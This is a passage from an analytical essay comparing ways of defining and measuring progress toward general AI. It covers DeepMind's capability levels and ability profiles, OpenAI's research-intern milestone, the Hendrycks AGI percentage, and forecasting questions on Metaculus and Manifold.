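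| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The same levels apply to narrow systems, so a chess program can be superhuman without being general. Because the levels don't depend on any theory of how to build AGI, they can't go wrong in the way GoodAI's order did. But for the same reason they are more of a scale than a roadmap, and give researchers no guidance on what to work on next.

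Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reports that even the 2025 update of Morris and colleagues' paper rated AI as emerging, not yet competent. He also notes that AI systems know more languages than any human and can do coding tasks of several hours at an expert level. A single level describes such uneven abilities poorly. Suppose, hypothetically, that one system beats 99% of skilled adults on 45 of 100 tasks and falls below the median on the other 55, while another barely beats the median on 60 and fails the rest. If "competent" means beating the median on most tasks, only the second system is competent, although many employers would prefer the first. The rating also depends on which tasks the evaluators choose, and Morris and colleagues did not fix a list.

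Google DeepMind's later framework, by Burnell and colleagues, replaces the single level with a profile of ten abilities. It came with a contest to build tests rather than AI systems. The contest offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five abilities that Burnell and colleagues thought most needed better evaluations. The top two entries in each category were to get $10,000 each, and the best four overall $25,000 each. This is a sensible use of a contest, since a roadmap doesn't help much if nobody can tell whether a system has reached its milestones. Learning was the subject of GoodAI's first round, and nine years later it was still among the abilities thought to need better tests most.

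One entry shows how much a test can differ from the ability it is meant to measure. Lothian (2026), in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, describes a benchmark in which models schedule employees' shifts. Conventional software can calculate the best possible schedule, so each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 instead of a pass or fail. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 shift slots, and the models' average score fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones.

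This scoring shows where a model's planning fails, but it doesn't produce a simple ranking. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 85.4 to 53.6 on medium-sized problems and lost by 31.2 to 47.6 on large ones. Shift scheduling also tests only planning, while the framework's executive functions include inhibition and cognitive flexibility too. Few people could schedule thousands of slots well by hand, so a model with a poor score might still be better than nearly everyone.

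The ten abilities do not include reliability. A model could have all ten and still use them too inconsistently for anyone to depend on it. In November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) announced a separate Google DeepMind test of reliability with 544 prompts, along with another hackathon.

The percentage that Hendrycks and colleagues calculate is more useful as a roadmap when broken into its parts. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Reasoning about new problems accounted for seven of those points, mathematics and hearing for six each, and vision and literacy for four each. Working memory and general knowledge accounted for the other three. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't change.

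These three abilities account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked. The models came out about two and a half years apart, so extending the trend in the total score would give 100% around early 2029. But more than half of the missing points were in areas with no measured progress, so the trend was a poor guide to when models would gain them. A single advance in memory could add several points at once, or the total could stall. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile largely for this reason.

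### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI has set itself milestones with dates. In October 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it expected to have AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as AI that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

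A deadline is useful because it makes it possible to miss a goal. But OpenAI's definition gives no success rate, so it is hard to say what would have counted as missing this one. An agent that completes one in ten of the tasks described can, in a sense, carry them out. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) also objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment of the result.

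The measurements partly support the claim. A human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits the words "under human direction", and human interns need help too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that agents' unaided success rate on tasks of this length rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Part of the rise may be due to researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. The figures also cover only tasks of up to a day's work, well short of the "few days" in the definition.

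The automated researcher planned for 2028 is a bigger step because, according to Fortune (2026), it could set its own research questions. In September 2026, people still set OpenAI's research priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what its agents wrote. Researchers interviewed for the company's November report criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders could judge the 2028 goal much better if OpenAI published a pass mark beforehand, such as a minimum share of the system's own projects that independent researchers consider worth continuing.

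Unlike most roadmaps, this one has a clear mechanism by which one milestone helps to reach the next, because an automated intern can do some of the work of building an automated researcher. Some evidence suggests this is happening, although it comes from a competitor. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR had no controlled experiment to confirm this, and the faster progress may not extend to research with less clear goals.

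Even if the mechanism works, it may not lead straight to general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues define "recursive AI" as AI that can carry out all of AI research and development by itself. They define it separately from AGI and say it could arrive before or after AGI. A system might be excellent at improving AI but unable to do many other things an educated adult can.

OpenAI wants governments to require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. This would give governments better notice than announcements timed by the companies, but only if the companies measured the same thing, which they currently don't. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, where "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. OpenAI's figure of 35% measures how often its agents succeed at the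 tasks researchers give them. A government couldn't tell which company was further along by comparing the two figures.

### Forecasts built on several milestones

Forecasters have tried to make general AI measurable by bundling milestones together. The best-known attempt is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question on a website where people predict events. For the question to resolve, a single system has to do four things:

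- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs
- score at least 90% on a difficult version of the Winograd Schema Challenge
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

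The system also has to be unified, so a developer can't simply join four specialised programs together.

A bundle of requirements is harder to meet than any one of them. If each of the four had an independent 80% chance of being met by some date, the chance of meeting all four would be only 41%. The chances aren't really independent, since a better model would probably improve at several tasks at once, but the date still depends mostly on the hardest requirement. Forecasters disagreed about which requirement was hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the Turing test, the only one with judges who try to make the system fail. A trader quoted in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a prediction market on much the same subject, bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule about a unified system.

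When that market opened, the median forecast on Metaculus was 18 October 2025. By December 2024, with 1,531 forecasters, it had moved back to 30 May 2027, despite rapid progress in the meantime. The forecasters may have expected AI to improve more slowly, or they may have read the requirements more carefully. The median alone is not enough to tell which.

Some of the requirements have also become less useful over time. Companies now train models on much of the internet, so outsiders can't easily confirm that the data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. The limit made sense as a guard against memorised answers, but it could now disqualify a model that is far better at mathematics than any school test requires. The requirement about *Montezuma's Revenge* can be checked only if someone makes the effort to run the test under the right conditions.

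The Turing test requirement depends on the Loebner Prize, a contest that is no longer held. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), had only five forecasters, whose median answer was July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as "ambiguous" about a month after it opened, probably because the contest had ended. The question on weakly general AI requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so it can still be resolved without the prize, but someone has to decide what the judges would have accepted.

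Replacing precise conditions with human judgement creates other difficulties. The Manifold market required industry experts to agree that weak AGI existed, and another trader objected that they would be biased. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model unable to create new capabilities for itself could still satisfy Metaculus's harder question about general AI. That market gave a 76% chance that the harder question would prove too weak, but only seven people had traded, and the market's creator would decide the result using their own sense of what counts as AGI.

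Questions about a single event with outside judges work better. One forecast listed by Metaculus gave 19 July 2026 as the median date for a publicly available language model to reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's and OpenAI's models reached gold in 2025, but neither was public at the time. NVIDIA's released system reached gold at the 2026 olympiad. The forecast was almost exactly right on a strict reading of "publicly available", but about a year too late on a looser one.

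The same page lists a forecast that AGI would follow 1.3 years after an AI passed the silver-medal Turing test. No jury ever awarded the medal, so the forecasters have no agreed date to count from. If the popular version of the test that OpenAI described in November 2025 had been enough, the forecast would imply AGI by early 2027.
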